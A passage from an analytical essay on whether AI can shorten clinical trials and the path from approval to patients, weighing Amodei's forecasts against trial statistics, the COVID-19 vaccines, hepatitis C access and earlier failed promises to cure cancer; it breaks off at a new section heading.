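p₁ and p₂ are the recovery rates without and with the drug. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the drug does nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If the drug raises recovery from 10% to 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 196 people per group.

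| Recovery with the drug (10% without it) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 12% | 3,834 |
| 15% | 683 |
| 20% | 196 |
| 30% | 59 |
| 60% | 11 |

The approximation is rough for very small groups, so an exact calculation for the last row would give a few more than 11. Still, a very small trial is enough to test a drug that cures half of the patients who would otherwise stay ill. Researchers can also stop a trial early if the effect is large enough.

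But the time shrinks much less than the number of patients. Suppose researchers recruit 40 patients a month and follow each one for a year. A trial with 392 patients would take about 31 months, including set-up and closing the database. A trial with 22 patients, 94% fewer, would still take about 21 months, which is only about 30% shorter.

Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo, who co-founded a project that campaigns for cheaper and faster trials, gives osteoporosis as an example. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs in rats whose bones respond much as women's do after menopause, and 83.7% of the drugs that reach Phase 3 succeed there, compared with 57.8% across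 all diseases. The trials nevertheless need 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

These trials are so large because fractures are rare. If 1% of women on an existing treatment break a bone during the trial and a new drug halves that risk, the formula gives about 4,700 women per group, or more than 9,000 in total, close to the size of the real trials. Even a trial of a drug that prevented every fracture would need almost 800 women per group. Amodei's explanation therefore applies best to diseases where the outcome is common and comes soon, and poorly to osteoporosis and many other slow diseases of old age.

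Small trials also reveal little about rare harms. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, the chance that it harms none of 3,000 is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5%. A company that treats 3,000 people without a case can only just rule out a harm that common with the usual 95% confidence. If it treats 11 people without a case, the true rate could still be almost one in four. Regulators might accept that uncertainty for a drug that cures a deadly cancer, but probably not for one that healthy people would take for decades to prevent Alzheimer's.

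### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei uses the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 to show how fast approval can be when something works very well. He writes that it took nine months and arguably should have taken about two. The nine months run from Moderna's first injection of a volunteer in March 2020 to the US emergency authorisation of its vaccine that December. The FDA did not fully approve any COVID-19 vaccine until August 2021.

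The COVID-19 vaccines were very effective, but they had a head start. Researchers had spent years learning to deliver mRNA without causing dangerous inflammation. They had also learned from work on MERS, a related coronavirus, how to hold the spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. Moderna could therefore settle on a design within days after the new virus's genome was published.

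Companies then overlapped steps that they normally take one after another. Pfizer and BioNTech, for instance, combined Phases 2 and 3 in a single trial. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturers could start production early despite the risk of having to throw everything away.

Vaccine trials also went faster because COVID-19 infections were so common. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in late July and enrolled about 43,000 people. By mid-November, 170 of them had caught COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have taken roughly ten times as long to record as many cases.

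A two-month trial of a COVID-19 vaccine would have been very hard to achieve without deliberately infecting volunteers. The doses were three or four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after the second. Even Pfizer and BioNTech's trial was too small to detect the heart inflammation that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause. It affects very roughly one in 10,000 young men, the group most at risk, and health authorities noticed it only after millions of people had received the vaccines.

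Companies could overlap phases for cancer and Alzheimer's drugs too, but they would waste a lot of money. Only 28% of drugs pass Phase 2, so a company that always started Phase 3 early would usually be testing a drug that was about to fail Phase 2. Governments accepted such losses in 2020 because every month of the pandemic cost far more. If AI raised the pass rate to 80%, only one early start in five would be wasted. Better drugs could therefore shorten development even if no single trial became faster. This supports Amodei's case, and Teslo's distinction between success and speed leaves it out.

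Quick results are much harder to get when the outcome takes years to appear. A cancer trial can measure within months whether tumours shrink, but it may need years to find out whether patients live longer. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's could enrol so many older people that hundreds developed dementia in the first year. But the disease begins in the brain up to two decades before symptoms, so most of those hundreds would already have had extensive damage when they took their first dose, and even an excellent preventive drug might look useless after a year.

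### Measuring something sooner

A trial can be shorter if it uses a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size for survival or bone density for fractures. Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in further trials.

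The FDA approved imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. The drug blocks the single abnormal protein that drives the disease, and in early trials the cancerous cells disappeared from most patients' blood. Later follow-up confirmed the benefit, with 83% of newly diagnosed patients who started on imatinib in one large trial still alive after ten years. Amodei has this sort of drug in mind, but scientists had discovered the chromosome defect behind the disease in 1960, almost four decades before the first trial.

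The FDA gave bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, accelerated approval for breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth by more than five months in one trial. In later trials the delay was shorter, patients did not live longer, and some had serious side effects such as bleeding. The agency withdrew the breast cancer approval in 2011.

A good surrogate endpoint also attracts investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study by Budish, Roin and Williams that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA accepted surrogates for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but about half of those in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The economists estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner increases investment in it by 7 to 23%.

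AI could help find new surrogates by searching old trials for early changes that predicted what happened to patients later. But companies would have to share their records, and none has much reason to pay for a surrogate that its rivals could also use. According to Teslo, getting bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mainly because of scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process.

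### What AI does in trials now

The best evidence on recruitment comes from a randomized trial that Unlu and colleagues published in 2025. They divided 4,476 patients who might qualify for a heart failure study into two groups. Staff screened the medical records of one group by hand and used a language model to help with the other. With the model's help they found 458 eligible patients and enrolled 35, compared with 284 and 19 without it. If enrollment sped up as much at every hospital in a Phase 3 trial, recruitment might take eight or nine months instead of 16.

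The supply of patients would then become a tighter limit. Tomašev and colleagues point out that trials depend on volunteers, and that AI could worsen the shortage by designing treatments for ever smaller groups of patients. A drug for one mutation in one kind of cancer may have only a few hundred eligible patients in a country, even if a computer could find them all.

AI also drafts documents. Anthropic says the drug company Novo Nordisk used its models to cut the time needed to write a clinical study report from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. The claim comes from the supplier, and people still have to check the report, but saving even several weeks in each trial would be worthwhile.

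Simulated controls are more ambitious. A model learns from past patients how a disease usually develops and predicts how each new patient would do without the drug. Statisticians use these predictions to remove some of the random variation between patients, so the trial needs fewer people. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes, the required number falls by 0.4², or 16%. Researchers at Unlearn, a company that sells such predictions, applied them to an old Alzheimer's trial and estimated that it could have been 9 to 15% smaller, though the follow-up would have been just as long.

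Some researchers go further and replace the control group with records of earlier patients. OpenAI describes a planned trial for FOXG1 syndrome, a rare and severe brain disorder, that will compare treated children with symptom histories from other families' medical records. This design makes sense when there are too few children for two groups, but it is riskier than random assignment because children who join a trial may differ from those who don't in ways the records don't show.

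In December 2025, the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps assess liver disease in trials. OpenAI cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. Nobody has measured a saving of that size across the industry, and drug development as a whole got slower in 2025.

### Changing the rules

Many reformers want to start with Phase 1. *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that getting from a chosen candidate to the first dose in a person takes about 26.5 months in the United States and 19 in Australia. These figures are approximate because they come mostly from interviews. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews the science and the company only has to notify the national regulator. American companies do more manufacturing tests, partly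 because the FDA's expectations are so vague that companies would rather test too much than too little. In China, Phase 1 takes seven months on average, compared with 17 or more in the United States, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Congressman proposes draft legislation to accelerate US clinical trials*.

Seven or eight months is a small saving in a ten-year process, but a company saves that time on every new drug it tries. Teslo thinks the saving also matters for AI, because small early trials are the quickest way to collect the human data that the models lack.

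In September 2026 the FDA opened a pilot programme in which research institutions will help companies prepare their applications, and the agency will review each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole file (FDA 2026). IFP welcomes the pilot but warns that it could become another layer of review, because the FDA will still decide on every trial. IFP wants Congress to let qualified institutions make that decision, as ethics committees do in Australia.

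The FDA has also proposed changing the final stage of trials. Its June 2026 draft guidance describes the usual two large trials as one of several options and widens the circumstances in which one trial with supporting evidence would be enough, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). This would reduce costs and the number of patients needed, but often wouldn't save much time, because many companies already run their two Phase 3 trials in parallel.

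Requiring one trial instead of two would also weaken a safeguard against approving useless drugs. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in two. The FDA could compensate by requiring a stricter threshold or good supporting evidence, so the effect will depend largely on what it accepts in practice.

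Defenders of the present rules can point to disasters that careful testing prevented or could have prevented. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers took the antibody TGN1412 in quick succession and all suffered organ failure, although the dose was a 500th of one that had seemed safe in monkeys. More monkey tests would probably not have helped, but treating one volunteer first and waiting would have spared the other five. IFP reports that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence that its system is less safe. That is reassuring, but serious harm is so rare in early trials that a modest difference would be hard to detect.

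Large trials that measure outcomes such as death have also saved lives. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats as intended, but when researchers tested two of them against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. An AI trained on the medical knowledge of the time might well have recommended the drugs.

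Other proposals would make trials easier to run without lowering the standard of proof. OpenAI wants the government to invest in trial infrastructure and warns that the gains from AI will stall if the country can't test what the models produce. The FDA is experimenting with trials that report data to it in real time, according to HHS's *WTAS* (2026). *Auchincloss bill would embed trials in routine care, speed FIH starts* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill in Congress that would make trials part of routine medical care.

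During the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient nine days after its organisers drafted the plan, a step that usually takes seven months for a Phase 3 trial. They kept the paperwork short, used the health service's existing records and recruited thousands of patients in ordinary hospitals. Within about 100 days, they found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors had used the drug for decades and already knew its side effects, and the trial counted deaths within 28 days, so follow-up added only a month.

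## From approval to the patient

Britain's health service began treating Covid-19 patients with dexamethasone in June 2020, on the day the RECOVERY team announced its result. The drug was familiar and in stock, and the patients were already in hospital. Few new treatments have these advantages. Researchers call the time from a finding to its routine use in patient care the translation lag, and they usually quote a figure of 17 years.

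### Where the 17 years come from

The figure comes from Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, a review from 2000. It covered nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye tests for people with diabetes. For each, Balas and Boren divided the share of eligible patients who were getting it by the number of years since the landmark trial. Use had risen by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure would take 15.6 years (50 ÷ 3.2) to reach half of eligible patients. Adding about a year for a journal to accept and print the trial brings the total to roughly 17.

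They also split the 15.6 years in two. Other studies suggested that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for doctors to act on it.

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of delays in medical research and found that hardly any two measured the same thing. Some measured from ethics approval and others from a drug's first synthesis. Only Balas and Boren's study measured up to use in practice. Two other studies also reported 17 years, but one traced research on newborn babies back through four generations of papers, and the other gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to the market, roughly the point where Balas and Boren's lag begins.

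Morris and colleagues also argue that Balas and Boren's total should be 17 to 23 years, because evidence can take up to 13 years to reach the textbooks. This correction looks mistaken. Balas and Boren got the 9.3 years after textbooks by subtraction, so a longer wait for textbooks would shorten that period and leave the total unchanged.

The choice of starting point matters more. *Revisiting time to translation* (Khan, Chambers and Neta, 2021) repeated the exercise for five ways of preventing or detecting cancer and found an average lag of 15 years, ranging from 13 to 21. Mammography took the longest, 21 years from a 1971 trial report to 1992, when half of eligible American women were having it. Balas and Boren started from a 1982 follow-up of the same trial, which would make the lag ten years.

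The 17-year figure is still popular. In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) checked 135 recent articles that cited Balas and Boren and found that 77 repeated the number. They note that nobody has worked out how long the lag ought to be. Some delay protects patients. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors gave lidocaine to heart attack patients for 25 years without any evidence that it worked.

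Most of the measures in these studies are tests, check-ups or advice, and new drugs spread faster. In *Quantifying Market Trajectories* (2026), Tendler, Chaudhuri and colleagues followed 391 drugs launched in the United States between 2000 and 2023. The median drug took six years to get close to its peak sales. The fastest 5% took two years or less, while 13.6% took ten years or more. The study left out drugs with less than five years of sales data, so the worst failures are missing. Peak sales also don't mean that everyone who needs a drug is getting it.

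### What has to happen after approval

After a drug is approved, someone has to agree to pay for it. Many European health systems first assess whether it is worth its price, and then companies and governments negotiate that price. EFPIA's *Patients in Europe waiting longer for new medicines as inequality grows* (2026) covers 168 medicines authorised between 2021 and 2024. The median wait from authorisation to availability was 532 days, ranging from 56 in Germany to 1,201 in Romania, and on average 49% of the medicines were not available. EFPIA represents drug companies and wants governments to spend more, so the report contains little about the prices its members ask.

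Doctors also look to treatment guidelines, some of which include new drugs much sooner than others. *The Role of Pharmaceutical Innovation in Clinical Practice Guidelines for Chronic Diseases* counted 31 lung cancer drugs approved in the United States since 2000. Only 12 made it into the next edition of the main American guideline, whereas 35 of 41 made it into the European one. Doctors do not always wait for guidelines, though. Khan and colleagues found that four years before the first guideline recommended advising smokers to quit, half of American smokers who saw a doctor were already getting that advice.

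Manufacturing can delay even a very profitable drug. The FDA approved semaglutide for obesity in 2021 and listed it as in short supply from 2022 until early 2025. Other treatments need trained staff. In CAR-T therapy, technicians re-engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer, and only specialised hospitals can offer it.

Finally, patients must know they need the treatment and be willing to have it. The FDA approved a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, in 2006. Uptake among American adolescents rose from 16.6% in 2008 to 50.4% in 2016, according to Khan and colleagues. In 2018 it was 51.1%. Most families could get the vaccine free, so price can't explain why uptake stalled.

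### A fast vaccine and a slow cure

In June 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked how a vaccine might reach people in 17 months instead of 17 years. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated by late May 2021, less than 17 months after scientists published the virus's genome and under six months after the first authorisation. The government had ordered doses early and gave them away for free. Nobody needed a diagnosis to get one, and many people feared the disease.

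The pattern was different for hepatitis C, a viral infection that slowly destroys the liver. The first of a new generation of antiviral pills reached the American market in 2013. A course lasts 8 to 12 weeks and cures at least 95% of patients. Prescriptions rose quickly, peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, according to The Microbiologist's *Dramatic reduction in prescribing of hepatitis C antivirals*. Tendler and colleagues use one of these drugs, Harvoni, as their example of an early, sharp peak in sales.

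Prescriptions fell even though most infected people had not been cured. *Hepatitis C Virus Clearance Cascade*, an analysis by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that only 34% of people with a recorded infection had cleared the virus by 2022. A later study, described in CIDRAP's *Hepatitis C is curable*, used pharmacy data up to December 2025 and found that about one in three infected Americans gets the drugs. The government's target was at least 58%.

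Companies had sold the pills first to the patients who were easiest to reach. Many of the others don't know they are infected, or inject drugs and rarely see a doctor. Cost matters too. Managed Healthcare Executive (2023) reports that only one in six uninsured patients had been cured, though even among the insured it was only one in three. New infections also roughly doubled between 2013 and 2022, mainly through shared needles, and a cured patient can catch the virus again.

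Amodei says little about how approved drugs reach patients. He thinks medicine differs from technologies such as nuclear power because drugs, once developed, "generally are successfully deployed and used". The comparison is fair, and the sales figures support him for profitable drugs in rich countries. His claim holds up much less well for treatments that require finding people who feel healthy or persuading them to accept treatment. Hepatitis C should have been one of the easier cases, since the pills work so well and have few side effects.

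### Access worldwide

The gap is wider outside rich countries. Worldwide, only 20% of people with hepatitis C have received treatment since 2015, according to the World Health Organization's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026*. Between 2015 and 2024, annual deaths fell by 12%, to 240,000, and new infections fell by 8%.

Hepatitis B killed about 1.1 million people in 2024, 17% more than in 2015, although a vaccine has existed since the early 1980s and protects more than 95% of people who receive it. Newborns need a dose soon after birth because mothers can pass on the virus, but only 17% get one in WHO's African region. Deaths rose even though new infections fell by 32%, because the virus usually takes decades to cause liver cancer or liver failure. Most of the people dying now caught it long ago, so vaccinating babies can't help them.

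Amodei distinguishes between curing a disease and eradicating it. He suggests that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years if governments and charities make a huge effort. The hepatitis C pills fell well short of that in about nine years, and the 20% figure includes rich countries. Covid-19 vaccines were also slow to arrive. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

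Some campaigns have done far better. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, tested almost 50 million people in seven months in 2018 and 2019 and treated those infected with cheap, locally made drugs. WHO began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. These examples support Amodei's view that good decisions make a large difference. But doctors had been vaccinating against smallpox since 1796, so a vaccine alone was not enough.

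### Why a cure in year nine is too late

Suppose a million people have a chronic disease, and regulators approve a cure with one year left in a ten-year forecast. The cure works for 95% of those who take it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that nobody else falls ill and nobody dies.

| How the cure spreads | Share treated by the end of year ten | People still ill |
|---|---|---|
| By 3.2 percentage points a year, Balas and Boren's average | 3.2% | 970,000 |
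| Steadily, reaching everyone in six years | 17% | 842,000 |
| To half of all patients in the first year | 50% | 525,000 |
| To everyone in the first year | 100% | 50,000 |

Only the last row shows a 95% reduction, the figure Amodei considers possible for cancer. If the cure took six years to reach everyone, regulators would have to approve it by the end of year four, but drugs now need almost ten years of testing and review before approval. Amodei said in November 2026 that four diseases would be relics in less than a decade, and year nine of that decade ends in late 2035.

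A drug that only prevents the disease would work even more slowly. If patients live with the disease for ten years on average and the drug stopped every new case overnight, about nine-tenths of existing patients would still be ill a year later. A vaccine that stopped transmission of a short infection could make it rare within a year, because patients recover or die within weeks, but Alzheimer's, heart disease and most mental illnesses last much longer.

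### What AI could speed up

AI could most obviously help doctors keep up with the evidence. Balas and Boren cite an estimate that covering everything of possible medical importance would mean reading 6,000 articles a day. They also describe an analysis of 33 studies, with 54,693 patients, in which reminding clinicians about preventive care raised its use by 13.1%. The effect was largest for flu vaccination and smallest for cervical smears, and it did not grow as the reminders continued. These reminders were simple prompts, and a system that reads a patient's whole record might do better.

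But doctors have often already heard about the evidence. *Surgical implementation gap*, a study of English surgery, found that when surgeons and committees did not follow a trial's result, they had considered it and often had plausible reasons for their decision.

Finding patients is more promising. A language model has already helped hospital staff find more people eligible for a heart failure trial, and similar software could search medical records for untreated infections. Of the 47 million people with hepatitis C, 11 million have been diagnosed but are not being treated. Most of the other 36 million presumably don't know they are infected, so better detection could help them if they have medical records to search or can get a blood test. It would not help the 11 million who already have a diagnosis. Benjamin Rome, senior author of the study based on pharmacy data, told POZ, a magazine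 about HIV and hepatitis, that eliminating the disease would take "system-level changes, not just better screening".

Amodei expects AI to improve distribution logistics and to invent treatments that are easier to deliver, such as a malaria vaccine that needs only one dose. Such treatments may matter more than better logistics, because one that needs no refrigeration, specialist or return visit avoids several of the delays. He is less sure what to do about people who refuse treatment. He rejects coercion and hopes most will eventually accept treatment, as people have accepted earlier technologies.

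AI could also prepare a company's reimbursement application much faster, but paperwork explains little of the difference between Germany's 56 days and Romania's 1,201. Germany is quick mainly because its insurers pay for most new drugs from the day of launch and negotiate the price afterwards. Other countries that could afford to do the same could adopt this rule without AI.

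## Earlier promises of rapid cures and computer-made discoveries

Amodei and Hassabis predict that medicine will soon defeat its worst diseases. Others have made similar forecasts since at least 1969, and many of their deadlines have passed, so readers can check how those forecasts turned out.

### Three deadlines for cancer

In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer published a newspaper advertisement telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer, and proposed doing so by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. At the time, drugs could cure four of about 200 types of cancer. But Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, thought a cure was so close that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the moon landing.

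Nixon made the same comparison in January 1971, when he called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon", as quoted in *National Cancer Act of 1971*. In *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, Nixon (1971) added that money would not be enough and that it was "brainpower alone which can lead us to our goals". Much of the progress he cited was in animals, in which researchers could by then both cause and prevent cancer. He set no deadline and warned that the wait might be long. But the cancer specialist Otis Brawley recalls in a Retro Report documentary that some people expected to have solved cancer by 1976.

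*Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that the age-adjusted cancer death rate among American men continued to rise, from 249 per 100,000 in 1970 to 280 in 1990. In 1986 the federal National Cancer Institute set out to halve the cancer death rate by 2000. By the mid-1990s it was clear that this would not happen, according to *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control* (Friedman, 2009).

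In 2003 the NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set a goal of "eliminating suffering and death due to cancer" by 2015. He wanted to eliminate some cancers by then and turn the rest into chronic conditions, which is roughly what Kirchuk now considers a realistic goal for advanced cancer. In *2015*, an interview with Miller (2003), von Eschenbach compared knowledge of cancer to a penny that doubles every day and is worth over $5 million by day 30. His evidence was that the number of published cancer papers had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. That is one doubling every nine years, about as fast as the cost of a new drug was doubling under Eroom's law.

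Von Eschenbach also said that artificial intelligence had already found patterns of blood proteins that reveal early ovarian cancer. Statisticians who reanalysed the data in 2004 concluded that the patterns might have come from how laboratories had processed the samples.

Von Eschenbach wavered about how firm the 2015 goal was. In August 2003 he wrote in the National Cancer Institute's *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015* (2003) that it was "not a promise" and that the 1971 goal had been "really just a dream". By October, von Eschenbach (2003) was writing "We will not fail!" Two years later a senator asked what it would take to reach the goal by 2010. In *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, he replied that another $4.2 billion would at least narrow the gap. He expected 570,280 Americans to die of cancer in 2005, and about 596,000 died of it in 2015.

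The number of deaths rose because the population grew and aged. The death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023, according to the Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026*. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the fall largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Seven in ten patients now survive for at least five years after diagnosis, compared with half in the mid-1970s, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Part of that gain may not reflect longer lives, because a patient diagnosed earlier is more likely to be alive five years after diagnosis even if treatment doesn't help.

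A fall of 34% in 32 years is about 1.3% a year, and a century at that pace would cut the death rate by 73%. In his essay, Amodei puts the recent decline at about 2% a year, which would cut the death rate by 87% over a century. At either rate, a compressed century of ordinary progress would fall short of the 95% reduction he considers possible.

### The human genome

On 26 June 2000 Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome. He said it would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases" and that his generation's grandchildren might know cancer "only as a constellation of stars". Craig Venter, whose company had sequenced the genome in competition with the public project, said at the same event that there was at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes" (The White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair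 of England (via satellite)*, 2000).

Neither man gave a date, but in 2000 Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years, as quoted in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*. Ten years later he told HealthDay (2010) that most of the revolution was still 10 to 20 years away, which moved the expected date from 2015–2020 to 2020–2030.

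In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) also checked six predictions he had once made for 2010, none of which promised a cure. He judged that all six had come true, with some caveats, including genetic tests for a dozen conditions and a US ban on genetic discrimination. The cost of sequencing had fallen about 14,000-fold in a decade, but he called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and wrote that the Human Genome Project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. One reason was that researchers could explain only a small part of the inherited risk of common diseases, which depends on many genes.

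Cystic fibrosis, a disease that damages the lungs, is a simpler case because a single faulty gene causes it. Collins's laboratory and several others spent years and an estimated $50 million looking for that gene before they found it in 1989. By 2010, he wrote, a good graduate student could have done it in a few days. But the first drug to act on the underlying defect reached American patients in 2012 and suited only about 5% of them. A combination that suits about 90% followed in 2019. Faster sequencing would have shortened the search for the gene, but it would have saved few if any of the thirty years between its discovery and that treatment.

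### Drugs and materials by computer

In 1974 chemists were already trying to find cancer drugs with computers that learned to recognise patterns, according to Science News' *50 years ago, computers helped speed up drug discovery*. The best-known early claim appeared in a 1981 *Fortune* cover story about the drug company Merck. *An Updated Review on Developing Small Molecule Kinase Inhibitors* gives its title as "Next Industrial Revolution: Designing Drugs by Computer at Merck", and *Current perspectives and trend of computer-aided drug design* says the story started a craze throughout the industry.

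Merck's chemists used computer models to design a successful drug, the glaucoma treatment dorzolamide, but it did not reach the market until 1995. The models helped them fit the drug to its target, whose shape researchers had already worked out with X-rays. Lowe (2015), in *Tantalising technology*, describes joining the industry in 1989, when sceptical chemists put up a sign calling their laboratory the "brain-assisted drug design" group. More than 25 years later, chemists were still making and testing compounds the old way. Lowe complains that computational design "always looks like it's just about to work", but he thinks it would be just as wrong to conclude that it never will, because the methods have steadily improved.

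Drug researchers placed great hope in combinatorial chemistry in the 1990s. Chemists combined a set of building blocks in every possible way, producing huge collections of compounds to test. The early collections were often mixtures, and when one showed activity, chemists frequently could not tell which compound was responsible. By 2010 the technique had helped refine many drugs, but only one approved drug, the cancer treatment sorafenib, had come directly from such a collection. Scannell's account of Eroom's law would predict this result, since the technique supplied more candidates without showing which would work in patients.

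IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz, was an early attempt to use AI against cancer. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it would use Watson in its campaign to end the disease. The hospital spent about $62 million on the project and shelved it without using it to treat patients. A related product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments based largely on the judgement of doctors at one New York hospital. Such a system might spread good advice, but it was unlikely to produce cures that those doctors didn't already have.

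In November 2023, DeepMind announced that its AI had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, which the company equated with nearly 800 years of knowledge. Two materials scientists who examined the predictions found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Any that met all three criteria would still need to be made and tested.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Experts have also underestimated progress. Collins said at the White House that many people had thought the genome project unattainable. It then met every target on time or early, and the teams did most of the sequencing in the last 15 months. Collins (2003), in *Genomics*, called developing the technology for a $1,000 genome within a decade an "audacious" goal, and the industry reached it at most a few years late. The price of sequencing fell 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. Halving every two years, as Moore's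 law might suggest, would have reduced it only 32-fold.

AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures surprised people who knew the problem well. When it won the 2020 prediction contest, the structural biologist Janet Thornton said she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. COVID-19 vaccines also arrived sooner than most experts expected. Early in 2020 many considered a forecast of 12 to 18 months optimistic, because the fastest vaccine until then, against mumps, had taken about four years. Britain authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

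AI sceptics have made similar mistakes. In early 2023, Codon's *AI for Science* rightly mocked a 2008 prediction that large amounts of data would make scientific theory obsolete. The same essay stated that "We are creative; AIs are not", which is hard to defend now that an OpenAI model has produced hundreds of new mathematical results.

### What past failures can show

Reid (2026), in *Only a Constellation of Stars*, argues most directly from past failure. He counts 55 years of promises by respected institutions to cure everything. None came true, though most led to real if mundane progress, and he sees no public evidence that AI will change this. He blames the promises on incentives more than on anyone's character. The genetics centre he co-founded at the drug company Regeneron promised only to help define drug targets and improve drug development when it opened in 2014. It has since read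 the protein-coding DNA of almost three million people and found more than forty drug targets and treatment programmes.

Four of the old forecasts promised a large change for patients by a date that has now passed. The three cancer goals failed, and so, arguably, did Collins's transformation of treatment. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from a few cases, gives a rough chance that the next such forecast will succeed. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the chance is (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 17%. Even this is probably too precise, because three of the four forecasts concern the same disease in the same country, and famous failures are easier to find than modest forecasts that came true. It is also too early to judge some promises, such as the goal that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan set in 2016, which Duncan describes as eradicating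 disease by 2100.

Defenders of the AI forecasts can reply that none of the earlier technologies could do a researcher's work. A sequencer reads DNA but cannot work out what a gene does, and in the 1980s a chemist still had to decide what to do with a computer's suggestions. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would do the whole job. If so, the failure of earlier tools is weak evidence about what it could achieve. The reply is strongest where forecasts failed because researchers understood too little, as von Eschenbach thought had happened after 1971, because better researchers would provide that understanding.

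People have expected computers to do research before. In 1987 the computer engineer Gordon Bell wrote that the world was on the verge of seeing "the computer itself 'doing science'" (Bell, in *The Future of Scientific Computing*). He was decades early, but that doesn't prove today's forecasters are too.

The campaign against cancer is a better test of the reply, because it added researchers as well as tools. Nixon requested about $332 million for cancer programmes in 1972, and by 2005 the National Cancer Institute was spending almost $5 billion a year, roughly three times as much after inflation. Knowledge of cancer grew enormously, but deaths fell slowly and late. Tripling the money is still a small increase compared with adding millions of artificial researchers, so this history doesn't rule out a much larger effect from AI.

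### One step and the whole path

The forecasts also differ in how much had to go right.

| Forecast | What it covered | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer (1969) | Research to patients' health | 1976 | Death rate still rising |
| Sequence the human genome (1990) | One research task | 2005 | Finished in 2003 |
| Transform treatment through genetics (2000) | Research to patient care | 2015–2020 | Large gains for some cancers and rare diseases |
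| $1,000 genome (2003) | One research task | 2013 | Reached between 2014 and 2016 |
| End suffering and death from cancer (2003) | Research to patients' health | 2015 | About 596,000 US deaths that year |
| COVID-19 vaccine (2020) | Research to authorisation | 12–18 months | Under 11 months |

Forecasts about a single research task did well, and some were too cautious. Most forecasts that covered the whole path from research to patients failed. The forecasters were often right that something had improved dramatically, such as the price of sequencing or the number of compounds a laboratory could make. But they wrongly assumed that treatments would improve at a similar rate, even though other steps were as slow as before. The COVID-19 vaccines are the exception, and governments and companies sped up the later steps for them too.

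Hassabis reasoned in much the same way on *60 Minutes* when he suggested that faster drug design could lead to the end of disease. Amodei's essay does consider trials and other limits, so his forecast would instead fail if AI helped with them much less than he expects.

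## How AI-discovered drugs have fared in trials

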